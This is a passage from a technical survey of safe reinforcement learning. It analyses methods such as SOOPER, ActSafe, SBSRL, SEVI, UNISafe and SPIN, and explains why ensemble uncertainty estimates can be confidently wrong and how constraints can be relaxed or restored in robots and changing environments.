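Here c is the ordinary cost, and ‖σ_n‖ combines the uncertainty about all the state variables into one number. The penalty works because two models can predict different future costs only if they predict different next states. Wendl and colleagues prove that the resulting difference in cost is at most proportional to the total uncertainty along the trajectory. If λ is large enough, the penalties add up to at least the gap between the average model and the worst one, so Q is an upper bound. An ordinary critic can learn Q from simulated episodes.

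Their theorem uses

λ = C · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √m) · β / s,

where m is the number of state variables, s is the standard deviation of the random noise in the motion, and C is the highest cost per step or a constant of the kernel, whichever is larger. Take C = 1, γ = 0.99, m = 4, β = 2 and s = 0.1. Then λ is 5,940. An uncertainty of 0.001 at every step, a hundredth of the noise, would add 594 to the predicted cost, although no policy could have a discounted cost above 100. With these numbers the car would follow the prior policy almost all the time.

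In practice the designer has to choose λ. Wendl and colleagues compared several values on a simulated task in which a cart swings up a pole. Larger values made the agent keep to the constraint more reliably but modestly reduced its reward.

### Learning to do without the fallback

A car that keeps triggering the fallback earns little more than the prior policy would. SOOPER therefore trains the learned policy in simulated episodes that end when the test fails. The policy then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the prior policy would earn from there.

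Suppose a tight line past the tyres would earn 18 uninterrupted, but the test fails partway, when the car has earned 5. The prior policy would earn at least 6 more, so the simulated episode is worth 11. A wider line passes every test and earns 14, so the agent learns to take it. If the simulation had continued past the failed test, the tight line would have looked better at 18, and the real car would have kept choosing it and being interrupted.

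Wendl and colleagues tested this by removing the early endings on the cart-and-pole task and in a simulation of the race car. The agent's costs then stayed high, and it did not reach the best safe performance. With the early endings, costs fell and the agent needed the prior policy less and less often. The method also turns a constrained problem into an ordinary one, because the simulated agent only has to maximise reward.

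The learned policy also earns a bonus for visiting states where σ_n is large. Uncertainty makes an action less likely to pass the test but adds reward in planning, so the agent looks for unfamiliar situations from which it can still safely fall back on the cautious policy. The data it collects there reduce σ_n, which lowers Q and lets more actions pass. On the cart-and-pole task, the agent explored too little to extend what it could safely do when the bonus was small, and lost reward to unnecessary exploration when it was large.

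### What the theorems assume

The safety theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost stays within d in every episode of learning. It requires several conditions:

- The noise in the motion is independent from step to step and follows a bell curve.
- The motion, the reward and the cost change only gradually, and the designer knows limits on how fast.
- The motion has a norm of at most B, and the designer knows B, which is as hard to establish here as in SafeOpt.
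- The model is calibrated in the strict sense, for every state, action and episode at once.
- The prior policy respects the cap under every model that was plausible before learning began.

The last condition matters most at the start, because the car's first retreat is only as safe as the policy it falls back on. The algorithm cannot fix a prior policy that was unsafe from the beginning.

The guarantee caps only the average cost, so a few episodes may have costs far above d. Discounting weakens the guarantee further. With γ = 0.99, a collision after 200 steps counts for only 13% of its cost, and a car that makes 60 decisions a second takes 200 steps in 3.3 seconds.

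The second theorem concerns regret, the reward lost during learning compared with the best policy that respects the cap. Over N episodes, the total regret grows at most in proportion to

Γ^(7/2) · √N,

where Γ is the most information that the collected data could provide about the motion. If Γ stayed constant, a hundred times as many episodes would multiply the total loss by only ten, and the loss per episode would fall to a tenth. But Γ grows with the data, and the bound on the loss per episode shrinks towards zero only if Γ grows more slowly than about the seventh root of N. Very smooth functions meet this condition, and rougher ones may not.

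The regret theorem also assumes that the prior policy is at least as safe as the best policy in every state. If this is false, the agent approaches the best policy among those that always let it switch back to the prior policy without exceeding the safety limit. A better policy may remain out of reach, as in SafeOpt.

In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues replaced the calibrated model with an ensemble of neural networks and used the spread of the networks' predictions as σ_n. They also learned the reward and the cost from data. They found the ensemble's uncertainty reliable in practice, but no theorem guarantees that it is calibrated, and the networks can agree on a wrong prediction in unfamiliar conditions. The proofs explain why the design should work, but the evidence that it works with neural networks comes from the experiments.

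### Simulated robots and a real car

The main simulated test had five tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, making a two-legged robot walk, making a humanoid walk, steering a small robot around hazards, and driving the race car. In each task, the researchers trained the prior policy under altered dynamics, such as a different pole length or motor strength, and then continued learning under the true dynamics. The race car's prior policy came from a simple model that ignored tyre grip, and the car then drove in a more realistic simulation. To make the prior policies cautious, the researchers added to the cost wherever different versions of the altered dynamics predicted different outcomes.

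The experiments compared SOOPER with three other methods, all starting from the same prior policy. SAILR also switches to a backup policy when an action looks too risky. CRPO and a primal-dual method are standard ways of solving constrained problems, but they do not guarantee safety during learning. Over five random seeds per task, SOOPER kept to the constraint throughout learning on all five tasks. Wherever another method also did so, SOOPER matched or beat its reward. The constraint was checked using averages over batches of 128 episodes, so the results test the same kind of claim as the theorem and would not reveal a rare episode that far exceeded the limit.

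Other experiments changed one part of the set-up at a time:

- **Images instead of measurements.** On the cart-and-pole task, SOOPER stayed safe and came close to the best performance when it saw only small greyscale images.
- **The wrong kind of noise.** The researchers added disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions on a scale from −1 to 1, which breaks the theorem's assumption about noise. SOOPER still kept to the constraint on all five tasks, although the prior policies had never met such disturbances.
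- **A different learner.** When they combined the step-by-step test with CRPO, learning was still safe, but it was slower and earned less.
- **A simple brake.** On a navigation task with a goal half the usual size, a fallback that only braked also kept the robot safe, but the robot learned more slowly. Two versions that learned their policy from scratch had not succeeded after 200 episodes, so the prior policy is also valuable as a starting point for learning.

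The researchers then used data instead of a simulator to train a pessimistic prior policy. They collected 2 million transitions, each a record of one step, from a navigation task and trained the policy on them without new trials. SOOPER improved on this policy while staying within the constraint, and it outperformed all the comparison methods. Each departure from the policy learned from the fixed dataset must pass a test on the running machine, a check that DRCORL lacked.

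The real race car made 60 decisions a second, with delays in both its motors and the cameras that tracked it. Its prior policy came from a physics-based simulator of the car. In five repetitions, SOOPER learned to earn roughly twice the prior policy's reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout. The researchers repeated the experiment with a prior policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps of real driving, about ten minutes by their estimate. The car again improved and stayed within the limit. Five repetitions on one car and one course are a small sample, but they show that the method can cope with delays its theory does not cover.

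### Testing the policy before the episode

SOOPER developed from *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), an earlier algorithm by some of the same researchers. ActSafe tests a whole policy before each episode and allows it only if its expected cost stays within d under the worst plausible model. It begins with at least one policy known to be safe and learns in two phases. In the first, it ignores reward and chooses the allowed policy that will encounter the most uncertainty, which narrows the band and allows more policies. In the second, it pursues reward within the enlarged set.

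As and colleagues prove that every episode is safe, with high probability, and that the final policy is close to the best one the algorithm could safely reach. The number of episodes required grows at least as fast as the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number of episodes by at least 64. The theorem sets no lower limit on the reward the agent earns in the first phase, a gap that SOOPER's regret theorem fills.

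On two simple tasks with Gaussian process models, ActSafe incurred no safety cost during exploration, while a version that used only the average model was unsafe. ActSafe also settled at a lower reward, which As and colleagues attribute to its pessimism. For tasks with camera images, they used neural networks and first gave every method 200,000 steps of data collection, less than 5% of all the data, in which violations did not count. ActSafe then violated the constraint much less than the comparison methods, though one of them earned slightly more reward. A designer without a simulator or a supervised test site could not collect those first steps safely.

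Vignola and colleagues object that both ActSafe and SOOPER are too conservative. Their method, SBSRL, instead checks the cap in each of a finite set of sampled models. SOOPER's penalty adds up the largest error that could occur at each step, as if every prediction were wrong in the most harmful direction. A sampled model has one particular pattern of errors, some of which may cancel out over an episode. SBSRL also replaces the exploration bonus with a minimum amount of uncertainty that each policy must meet. This requirement has no effect if the policy with the highest reward is already informative enough.

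For the proof, at least one sample has to lie close to the true motion, and the cap has to be lowered slightly to cover the remaining difference. With probability 1 − δ, such a sample exists if the number of samples M is at least

ln δ / ln( 1 − exp( −m (B²/2 + φ) ) ),

where m is again the number of state variables and φ is a positive number that increases as the required closeness becomes stricter. With m = 4, B = 2 and δ = 5%, the formula demands about 8,900 samples even if φ is set to zero. With B = 10, the norm in Fiedler and colleagues' tests, it demands more than 10⁸⁷.

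Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples with Gaussian processes and, in the larger tasks, five neural networks. They describe the neural network version as a heuristic that the theorems don't cover. The proof doesn't cover their main Gaussian process experiments either, because these draw a fresh sample at each step, which is faster than the method in the proof. Like SOOPER, SBSRL therefore has a theorem for an idealised algorithm and encouraging results for one that needs less computation.

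They compared the two methods on five simulated tasks, with 25 runs each. SBSRL stayed safe in every episode and earned more reward than the other safe methods. The comparison may favour SBSRL, because SOOPER's prior policy came from SBSRL's own offline training rather than from a procedure designed to produce a cautious fallback. Their tests on the real car did not include SOOPER.

SBSRL chooses a policy before the episode and follows it to the end. If the car hits a tyre early and uses up most of its safety budget, nothing in the algorithm makes it drive more carefully afterwards. SOOPER tracks the safety cost as it accumulates, so the same collision leaves less of the budget for later risky actions and may make the car switch to the prior policy immediately. For a machine with a reliable fallback, this is a strong reason to accept some extra caution.

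### What caution costs, and an attempt to reduce it

Too much caution can also make learning harder. An agent improves its policy by following the slope of its critic, which shows where cost falls. Suppose three steering angles have true costs of 2, 5 and 9. If a pessimistic critic rates them all at about 10, they all look risky and the agent can't tell which way to turn. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) criticise the conservative safety critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues for this problem, since it is trained to overestimate the risk of the actions its policy favours.

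Their alternative, the Uncertain Safety Critic, concentrates pessimism where the critic is uncertain and the predicted cost is high. For each recorded action, it computes a score u, which measures how strongly that example could change the critic's parameters. The weight on pessimism is ln(1 + u), doubled if the predicted cost is above the current batch's average. A familiar action with a below-average predicted cost and u = 0.1 gets a weight of 0.095, while an unfamiliar action with an above-average predicted cost and u = 9 gets 4.6, about 48 times as much.

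A second step selects the most uncertain actions and moves their estimated costs towards values interpolated from similar actions for which the critic's uncertainty is low. This step adds no observations and assumes that cost changes smoothly between neighbouring actions. A small hazard between two safe actions would violate that assumption.

Bethell and colleagues compared four agents on six simulated tasks. The first has no safety critic. Each cell shows the average reward, then the average cost.

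| Task (cost limit) | No safety critic | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 (1) | 6.57 (1.05) | 6.60 (1.02) | 6.56 (1.03) | 6.55 (0.96) |
| CarGoal2 (5) | 8.74 (5.36) | 7.54 (5.65) | 8.65 (5.28) | 8.84 (5.05) |
| CarButton1 (5) | 6.20 (9.50) | 5.12 (5.96) | 5.48 (5.57) | 6.38 (6.01) |
| CarButton2 (5) | 7.51 (10.30) | 2.48 (4.04) | 6.45 (6.49) | 7.69 (6.32) |
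| FetchReach (5) | −4.36 (8.19) | 1.98 (3.18) | −1.53 (3.91) | 3.92 (3.20) |
| HalfCheetah (0.1) | 5.71 (21.82) | 3.19 (0.32) | 4.13 (2.71) | 3.76 (0.20) |

The new critic earned the highest reward on four of the six tasks. But its average cost was above the limit on four of the six, by 1% on CarGoal2 and by 100% on HalfCheetah. On CarButton2, only the ordinary critic met the limit. Its agent earned about a third of the new method's reward, but the new method exceeded the limit by 26%.

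The paper's headline figure, a reduction of about 40% in safety violations, comes from CarButton1, where the cost fell from 9.50 for the agent with no safety critic to 6.01. The ordinary critic had already reduced the cost to 5.96.

The evidence about slopes is stronger, though it covers only CarGoal2. When the researchers compared each critic's map of costs with the true one, the error in the slope was 0.58 for the ordinary critic, 1.95 for the conservative one and 0.10 for the new one, about 83% lower than for the ordinary critic. So the conservative critic did distort the information an agent needs to improve. The effect on reward is less clear, because the agent with the conservative critic earned more reward than the one with the ordinary critic on four of the six tasks.

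The Uncertain Safety Critic guides learning better, but it does not provide a bound. Its score u has no confidence level, and no theorem establishes how often the true cost exceeds the estimate. A designer could train the learned policy with such a critic and use a separate test like SOOPER's to decide when the prior policy takes over. A mistake in the critic would then waste training time without making the test less strict.

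## Neural network uncertainty that is confident and wrong

DRCORL and SOOPER both train several neural networks and treat the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty σ. The spread is a reliable measure of uncertainty only if the networks make different mistakes. Suppose five critics estimate the risk of an action as 1.5%, 1.75%, 2%, 2.25% and 2.5%. Their mean is 2% and their standard deviation is 0.35 percentage points, so the upper bound is 2.7% with β = 2 and 3.1% with β = 3. A designer who tolerates a risk of up to 5% would relax the constraint.

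If the true risk is 20%, β would have to be at least 51 for the bound to reach it. In the 10,000-run SafeOpt test, a valid multiplier prevented every violation, but no multiplier is usable here, because with β = 51 even an action with an estimated risk of 0.5% and a σ of 0.1 percentage points would have a bound of 5.6% and stay forbidden.

### What disagreement leaves out

Each prediction is the sum of the truth, an error b that all the critics share, and an error e that belongs to one critic:

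prediction of critic i = true risk + b + eᵢ.

Subtracting one prediction from another removes the shared error b, so the spread depends only on the individual errors. Adding critics makes the estimate of the spread more precise but does not change b. Shared errors are common because the critics usually have the same architecture, training data and training targets. For example, if all the recorded drives were on dry floors, five critics may predict the same overly short braking distance on a wet floor. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) warns that, in networks that replace engineering simulations, closely correlated ensemble members also produce a low uncertainty estimate even when their common prediction is inaccurate.

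In a deep ensemble, the standard version of the method, the networks differ only in their random starting values and the order in which they see the data. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that comes from which dataset was drawn and a part that comes from randomness in training. A deep ensemble captures only the second part, which seemed to be the larger one in the paper's experiments. This may explain why ensembles often work well. Training each network on a different resample of the data would also capture the first part, but resampling cannot add situations missing from the original data, such as a wet floor.

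Young goes further and argues that disagreement does not measure epistemic uncertainty at all. In the hidden coin flip example, half the members of an ideal ensemble would predict one outcome and half the other. But ordinary training rewards each network for predicting 50%, so they all converge on that answer and the disagreement disappears. When the data do not determine a single answer, the remaining disagreement reflects the random starting values and the training settings.

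Experimental results are more mixed. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes deep ensembles as the usual standard of comparison, although their lead narrows once the individual networks are well calibrated. In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), ensemble disagreement reliably rose with the error when climate change altered the ocean conditions used to predict El Niño. In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026), severe blurring of brain scans raised disagreement by about 31%, while a single network's confidence barely changed. However, the disagreement became slightly worse at locating errors within a scan.

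*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) tested ensembles of networks that make predictions about connected items. The networks in each ensemble had different internal weights but computed nearly the same function, so their predictions still agreed under changed conditions where their errors grew. Agreement is therefore weak evidence of safety, although disagreement is still a useful warning.

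### Checking a robot arm's actions

Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, compared several safety predictors on the same robot tasks. In their system, a robot arm learns by trial while a safety critic checks each action before the arm carries it out. If either the predicted risk or the uncertainty reaches its threshold, a recovery policy trained on human demonstrations of escaping unsafe situations takes over. The learner regains control once both values for its proposed actions are below their thresholds, but the constraint can return at any step.

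Separate thresholds on predicted risk and uncertainty are weaker than a test on μ + βσ, because an action just below both thresholds passes. The researchers chose the thresholds that best separated safe from unsafe actions in 50 successful and 50 failed runs, so the risk threshold is not a tolerance in the usual sense. For inserting a USB connector, it was 0.65, a level of predicted risk that few designers would accept.

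SEVI's critic is evidential, which means that one network outputs both a prediction and the strength of the evidence for it. It produces four numbers: the predicted risk on a transformed scale, and three others, ν, a and b, which determine the epistemic uncertainty:

b / ( ν(a − 1) ).

ν is treated as an amount of evidence. With a = 3 and b = 1, a ν of 2 gives an uncertainty of 0.25, below the USB threshold of 0.45. A ν of 0.5 gives an uncertainty of 1, which is above the threshold, so the recovery policy takes over. But the network learns ν like any other output rather than by counting observations, with a training penalty for assigning strong evidence to a wrong prediction.

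The researchers tested the critics on two simulated tasks (pulling the middle block from a stack of three and fitting a nut onto a peg) and on USB insertion with a real arm. They then changed the conditions, moving cameras and objects in the simulations and adding unfamiliar objects and cable layouts around the real arm. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsafe runs detected and the share of safe runs passed. Guessing scores 0.5. Dropout runs one network ten times with random parts switched off, and the ensemble has five critics.

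| Task and conditions | Point estimate | Dropout | Ensemble | Evidential critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, familiar | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Blocks, changed | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Nut, familiar | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Nut, changed | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| USB, familiar | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| USB, changed | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

Every method got worse under changed conditions. On the USB task, the ensemble's detection rate for unsafe runs fell from 82% to 43%, while the share of safe runs it passed rose from 75% to 85%, so it became more lenient when there was less reason to be. The evidential critic's detection rate fell from 82% to 57%, and on the nut task under changed conditions it found only 48% of the unsafe runs.

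The critic's advantage came from its uncertainty estimate. When the researchers used only its predicted risk, its accuracy under changed conditions was 0.66, 0.46 and 0.59 on the three tasks, about the same as the point estimate's. They also trained the critic on 20, 100 and 200 recorded failures from one awkward spot in the USB task. Its uncertainty there fell as the data increased, as epistemic uncertainty should.

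On the USB task, the ensemble's confidence was unreliable even under familiar conditions. The average gap between its confidence and its actual accuracy was 38 percentage points under familiar conditions and 30 under changed ones, compared with 7 and 9 for the evidential critic. The ensemble still ranked cases well by uncertainty, so a designer who checked only the ranking would have missed the problem.

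The researchers then let the arm learn with different checks in place. Each cell shows the final policy's success rate, followed by the number of unsafe events during training.

| Check on actions | Blocks | Nut | USB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 (270) | 0.52 (450) | 0.71 (56) |
| Point estimate of risk | 0.75 (220) | 0.61 (358) | 0.68 (35) |
| Evidential critic, risk only | 0.77 (234) | 0.63 (360) | 0.66 (32) |
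| Evidential critic, risk and uncertainty | 0.81 (154) | 0.67 (310) | 0.83 (15) |

Using the uncertainty made learning safer and more successful. But the real arm still had 15 unsafe events in a three-hour session, or one every 12 minutes, and Shithil and Liu claim no formal guarantee. They did not run the ensemble or dropout in this test, so it cannot show that an evidential critic keeps a learning robot safer than an ensemble would. They object to ensembles because of the extra computing time, but on the real arm the ensemble needed about 8 milliseconds per check, and the arm had 100 milliseconds for each decision.

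### Boats that choose their own data

In the SEVI tests, researchers deliberately changed the conditions. An agent can also change its own conditions, because relaxing a constraint takes it to places it has not visited before. *Better Calibrated, Better Planned* (Casado-Pérez, Popović and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop of this kind in mapping. Its system had no safety constraint to relax, and errors resulted in an inaccurate map.

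Four simulated boats sample an oil spill. A model uses the samples to reconstruct the whole map and estimate its uncertainty for each cell, and most of the planners tested use this uncertainty to choose where the boats go next. The neural networks were trained on spills sampled along random paths, where typically 22% of the samples were on the oil. When planners used the networks' uncertainty to direct the boats, 49% to 82% of the samples were on the oil.

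The ensemble's calibration improved with more samples when test spills were sampled along random paths, but more samples made its map worse once the boats chose their own paths. The table shows the typical error with a planner that looks many steps ahead, on a scale from 0 (clean water) to 1 (full oil cover). The last row uses a different set of maps.

| Distance each boat may travel (cells) | Ensemble | Evidential network | Gaussian process |
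|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.123 |
| 100 | 0.097 | 0.024 | 0.110 |
| 150 | 0.122 | 0.023 | 0.085 |
| 300 | 0.135 | 0.020 | 0.054 |

The same thing happened within a single mission. The ensemble's error was lowest after a fifth of the journey and then nearly doubled. With one planner, its error reached about 0.5 even in cells that the boats had already measured, while its average predicted uncertainty fell.

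The ensemble's boats had collected good samples. The evidential network reconstructed the map from them with an error of only 0.020. To find the cause of the ensemble's failure, the researchers kept the boats' paths but changed the spill, so that 41% of the samples landed on oil instead of 56%. The amount by which the ensemble's error exceeded the evidential network's fell from 0.116 to 0.064, so concentrating samples on the oil was a major cause of the failure.

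An agent with a safety constraint would face the same loop with more at stake. If its σ shrank as its error grew, the margin βσ would shrink too, and the agent would relax more constraints based on misleading data. Testing the critic on held-out records beforehand would not reveal the problem, just as the random-path test did not reveal it for the boats.

The evidential network's success carries over less well to safety tests. The planners rescaled each uncertainty map to run from 0 to 1, so they used only the relative uncertainty of cells. Casado-Pérez and colleagues accept that evidential uncertainty is a heuristic and argue that this does not matter for ranking. But a safety test compares μ + βσ with a fixed tolerance, so the size of σ matters as well.

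### Risks that exist only in the network

A designer who wants to limit rare disasters needs to know the whole range of possible outcomes. Distributional reinforcement learning trains a network to predict a probability distribution over returns for each action, instead of an average. Unlike the epistemic σ, this distribution is meant to describe randomness in the world, but designers use it in a similar way to choose the safer action.

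In *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, Prasad (2026) tested such predictions from 33 agents trained with three algorithms on small versions of the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix. Prasad looked for states where the network predicted a risk trade-off between its two best actions, meaning that neither was better across the whole range of outcomes. For each action, Prasad then restarted the game from that state 2,000 times and compared the results with the prediction.

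Between 40% and 95% of the strongest reported trade-offs were wrong when checked against the real outcomes, depending on the game and the algorithm. The reported and true trade-offs were almost uncorrelated. For one of the algorithms, Prasad randomly shuffled the reported values among the states and found that 81% of the shuffled values were wrong, which was not significantly different from 79% of the unshuffled ones. In some Breakout states the ball was already lost and every continuation gave the same return, but the network still reported a trade-off.

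To check whether the audit was at fault, Prasad also ran it on a simple game with gambles of known size. It confirmed 97% of the reported trade-offs there, and the correlation with the truth was 0.92.

These networks mostly predicted risk differences that did not exist, whereas the five critics failed to detect a real danger. Acting on the false predictions can still be harmful. In the Seaquest states with the strongest predicted differences, one algorithm's predictions identified the action with the better worst-case outcomes only 34% of the time, while choosing the action with the higher average identified it 63% of the time. In Breakout, the predictions were right 81% of the time and the higher average was right 44% of the time. Prasad found no way to tell in advance whether the predictions or the average would be more accurate in a given game.

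Agents that differed only in their random start seldom reported the same trade-offs, so the errors were mostly specific to individual agents, and averaging should reduce them. An ensemble of five agents cut the share of reported trade-offs that were refuted from 95% to 57% in Asterix, but only from 100% to 98% in Seaquest, and the correlation with the truth stayed close to zero.

Recalibration, which adjusts the predictions to match known outcomes, worked in the simple game but not in the Atari games. There it passed the audit only by shrinking the strongest reports to between 12% and 22% of their size, after which the network identified none of the real trade-offs. Rescaling can correct a σ that is consistently too small, but it cannot add information that the network never learned. It would not have corrected the five critics, because held-out drives on dry floors might justify raising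 β from 2 to 4 but not to 51. UNIQ's rescaling has the same limit.

Prasad's results come from games and do not establish how often a robot's critics fail this way. The audit needs a simulator that can restart from any state thousands of times.

### Taking the highest of four critics

For the five critics, the heuristic in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* would give 2.5%, even lower than the bound with β = 2. The method compares the highest of four cost estimates with the agent's remaining budget, and makes actions less likely if their estimated cost seems too high.

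To test the heuristic, the researchers checked whether the estimate for each step was at least as high as the cost just incurred plus the discounted estimate for the next state. An upper bound should always pass this check. The table shows the share of steps that passed.

| Environment | Mean of four critics | Highest of four critics |
|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| Point robot | 93.2% | 89.8% |
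| Car | 78.6% | 89.8% |
| HalfCheetah | 72.8% | 70.5% |
| Ant | 88.6% | 89.9% |

Taking the highest estimate helped in three environments and made the result slightly worse in two. It can make the result worse because it raises the estimate for the next state as well as the current one. Even in the best case, one step in ten failed. Like UNIQ's one-step errors, the check would miss most errors that the critics share, because both sides of the comparison come from the critics.

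The method also multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5, depending on the task, before the comparison, which makes it less cautious. It still improved on the policy it was protecting, and on the ant it cut the average cost by 74% while raising the reward by 31%. Those are good practical results, but the highest of four estimates is still not an upper confidence bound.

### Treating unfamiliar situations as failures

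A safer response to poor predictions is to forbid the situations where they are likely. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) applies this idea to robots that plan with a world model, a network that predicts the results of an action. In one example, a simulated car drives into a hazard that is missing from the training data, and the model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place. A safety check that relied on this prediction would approve the action.

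UNISafe counts any predicted step whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold as a failure, alongside known failures such as a falling block. It then works out how close the robot would come to failure if it acted as safely as possible from then on. If that is too close, a fallback policy takes over. CPQ similarly treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe, but UNISafe also looks ahead and steers the robot away before it reaches an unfamiliar situation.

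The researchers set the threshold using conformal prediction on held-out runs. They choose a level that most steps in most of those runs do not exceed, which guarantees that a new run under the same conditions will rarely cause an alarm. This limits false alarms but not the number of dangerous steps that pass without an alarm.

The filter's accuracy depends heavily on its threshold. In a test where the car's training data contained no failures, the filter correctly classified 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones using the calibrated threshold. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the figure for unsafe states to 43%.

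Another test of UNISafe used a simulated block-pulling task with 1,000 starting positions. Without a filter, 41% of runs ended in failure. A filter that covered only the recorded kinds of failure reduced this to 30%, and UNISafe reduced it to 20%. UNISafe intervened in 38% of cases, compared with 7% for the other filter, and left 8% of runs unfinished. A version of UNISafe that did not separate lack of knowledge from ordinary randomness failed in 18% of runs but left 28% unfinished.

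One run in five still failed with UNISafe. Seo and colleagues point out that the model can make wrong predictions even in familiar situations. The alarm also depends on disagreement within an ensemble of networks, so it does not go off if they all make the same confident mistake in an unfamiliar situation.

Observed outcomes can reveal an error that all the critics share, which comparing the critics with each other would miss. Prasad recommends checking predictions against outcomes at the decisions where the agent uses them. For the action that five critics rated at 2%, if the true risk were 20%, 30 supervised trials would have a 96% chance of producing at least three accidents. If the critics were right, that chance would be only 2%. A robotics laboratory can run such trials if an accident means a bent connector. A hospital cannot, so it has more reason to keep the constraint wherever it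 has few records, even if all its models agree.

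## Changing environments: when a relaxed constraint must come back

Thirty supervised trials can expose an error that five critics share, but they only test the robot as it was that day. Brakes wear out, and a patient's response to insulin changes over time. An upper bound that was correct when the agent relaxed a constraint can therefore be wrong a month later, even if the statistics were sound.

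### How evidence ages

Suppose a robot has completed 300 trials of a forbidden manoeuvre without an accident. The zero-accident formula gives an upper bound of 0.99%, just under a tolerance of 1%, so the designer lifts the ban. The formula gives every trial the same weight, whether it took place this morning or a year ago. A crude correction is to reduce each trial's weight by 1% for every later trial. The weights then add up to

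1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99²⁹⁹ = 95.1,

and 95.1 clean trials give a bound of 3.1%, so the ban returns.

This discounting is only an illustration and carries no guarantee, because the binomial formula assumes that all trials share one accident rate. If they did, there would be no reason to discount any of them. The discounting also reacts slowly to sudden changes. If the brakes failed ten trials ago, 90% of the weight would still come from trials with good brakes.

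The result depends heavily on the decay rate. At 1% per trial, the weights cannot add up to more than 100, so the bound never falls below 2.95%, and no clean record, however long, could meet a tolerance of 1%. Meeting it would require a decay rate of about a third of 1% per trial or less. Someone has to set the rate by judging how fast the environment changes, because a clean record does not contain that information.

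Restoring a ban also stops the trials that provide evidence about the risk. The old evidence keeps losing weight and nothing replaces it, so the ban becomes permanent unless someone arranges new supervised trials.

### Forecasting how two policies will perform

The methods for safe policy improvement described earlier assume that an action in a given state has the same probabilities of each result today as it had last year. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, drop this assumption. ("MDP" stands for Markov decision process.) Their algorithm, SPIN, starts from a safe policy π_safe, such as a doctor's initial prescription, and aims to choose a policy π for which

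Pr( ρ(π, k + h) ≥ ρ(π_safe, k + h) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here k is the latest episode, h is the number of episodes to look ahead, and ρ is the expected return in that future episode. If the cost is the loss compared with the safe policy, the tolerance is zero.

No method can achieve this if the environment may change arbitrarily. Limiting how fast the environment changes is not enough either, because small changes in each step accumulate over an episode. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the transition probabilities in each state shift by a total of 0.001 between episodes. By the paper's formula, a policy's expected return can then change by up to 9.9 from one episode to the next. After about 20 episodes, the possible change covers the whole range of returns, from −100 to 100. Chandak and colleagues therefore assume that each policy's performance follows a smooth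 curve over time, with independent noise around it.

The algorithm tests a candidate policy in four steps:

1. For each past episode, it uses importance sampling to estimate what the candidate would have earned.
2. It fits a smooth curve to these estimates and extends the curve h episodes into the future.
3. It puts a confidence bound on this forecast, and does the same for the safe policy.
4. It adopts the candidate only if the lower bound on the candidate's future return is above the upper bound on the safe policy's. Otherwise it runs the safe policy again.

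Suppose a candidate policy would have earned 10, 9, 8 and 7 in the last four months, while the safe policy earned 7.5 each month. The candidate's average is 8.5, so a test that ignores time would rank the candidate higher. But if the decline continues, the candidate will earn 6 next month, which is a reason to keep the safe policy.

The third step is difficult because the single history produces only one forecast. SPIN uses the wild bootstrap to create artificial histories. If the fitted curve is at 8.2 in some episode and the estimate was 8.5, the error is 0.3, and a coin flip determines whether the artificial history has 8.5 or 7.9 there. After a coin flip for every episode, the algorithm fits a new curve and makes a new forecast. Repeating this many times shows how widely the forecasts vary. The lower bound is the original forecast minus t*ŝ, where ŝ is the forecast's estimated standard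 deviation and t* is a multiplier taken from the artificial forecasts. The multiplier has the same role as β, but it is calculated from the data. Each error stays with its own episode, so the method can handle episodes that are much noisier than others.

Chandak and colleagues prove that the interval reaches its stated confidence level as the number of episodes grows without limit, so the level is approximate with a finite history. SPIN uses separate data for the search and the test, as high-confidence policy improvement does, but it reuses the test data in later rounds, which weakens the guarantee slightly more.

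They tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system, where the user's interests changed with the seasons, and on a diabetes simulator, where a patient's insulin sensitivity drifted from day to day. The permitted failure rate was 5%. The table shows how often each method chose a policy worse than the safe one in the recommender test, followed by its average improvement over the safe policy.

| Method | No change | Slow change | Medium change | Fast change |
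|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.0% (0.62) | 4.7% (0.28) | 6.4% (0.21) | 6.6% (0.18) |
| Safety test that assumes no change | 0.0% (0.85) | 19.8% (0.12) | 15.3% (0.07) | 11.9% (0.07) |
| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4% (0.73) | 37.6% (0.22) | 40.2% (0.16) | 38.6% (0.19) |

The method that assumes no change failed most often when change was slow. Fast change makes past returns vary widely, which widens the confidence intervals, so the method rarely leaves the safe policy. Slow change leaves the intervals narrow while the estimates go out of date, so gradual drift is a reason for more concern when using this method. SPIN was much safer, though it slightly exceeded the 5% limit at the two higher speeds of change. In the diabetes experiment, where performance did not always follow the assumed kind of curve, both methods improved on the safe policy by similar amounts, but only SPIN kept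 the failure rate near the target.

SPIN does not cover sudden changes, such as damage to a robot, or changes that the agent causes. The second exclusion matters for relaxed constraints because a robot allowed to drive faster may wear out its brakes.

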